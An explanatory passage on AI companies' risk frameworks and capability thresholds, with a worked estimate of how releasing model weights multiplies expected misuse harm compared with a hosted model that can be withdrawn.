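Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. It has run trials with people in addition to benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues note that its report on Claude 4 included a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so METR's description of the company's halting conditions may no longer apply.

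These frameworks aren't a settled method. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, and warn that some of the companies' practices fit poorly with established risk management.

#### Releases that can't be undone

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. At the middle values of the worked estimate, with 100 attempts a year, AI adds about 1.8 successes annually. If the company notices the misuse and withdraws the model after a month, AI will have added about 0.15 successes. If the weights are public and attackers use them for three years, it will have added 5.5. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, but the expected harm is 36 times greater with public weights, so releasing them may require a precaution that isn't worthwhile when the company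 hosts the model.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, uses this argument to treat biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw. It predicts that small-scale misuse will come first and that people will notice it. This is plausible for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers make many attempts and most successes do limited damage, but less so for espionage, which may go undetected for months.

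The argument is weakest for biology, because the first successful misuse could also be the worst. Withdrawing the model afterwards would stop other people from using it but wouldn't stop an outbreak. OpenAI's framework addresses this by concentrating on severe harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company that relies on withdrawing a model therefore needs to show that it would notice misuse in time and that the harm done before then would be tolerable.
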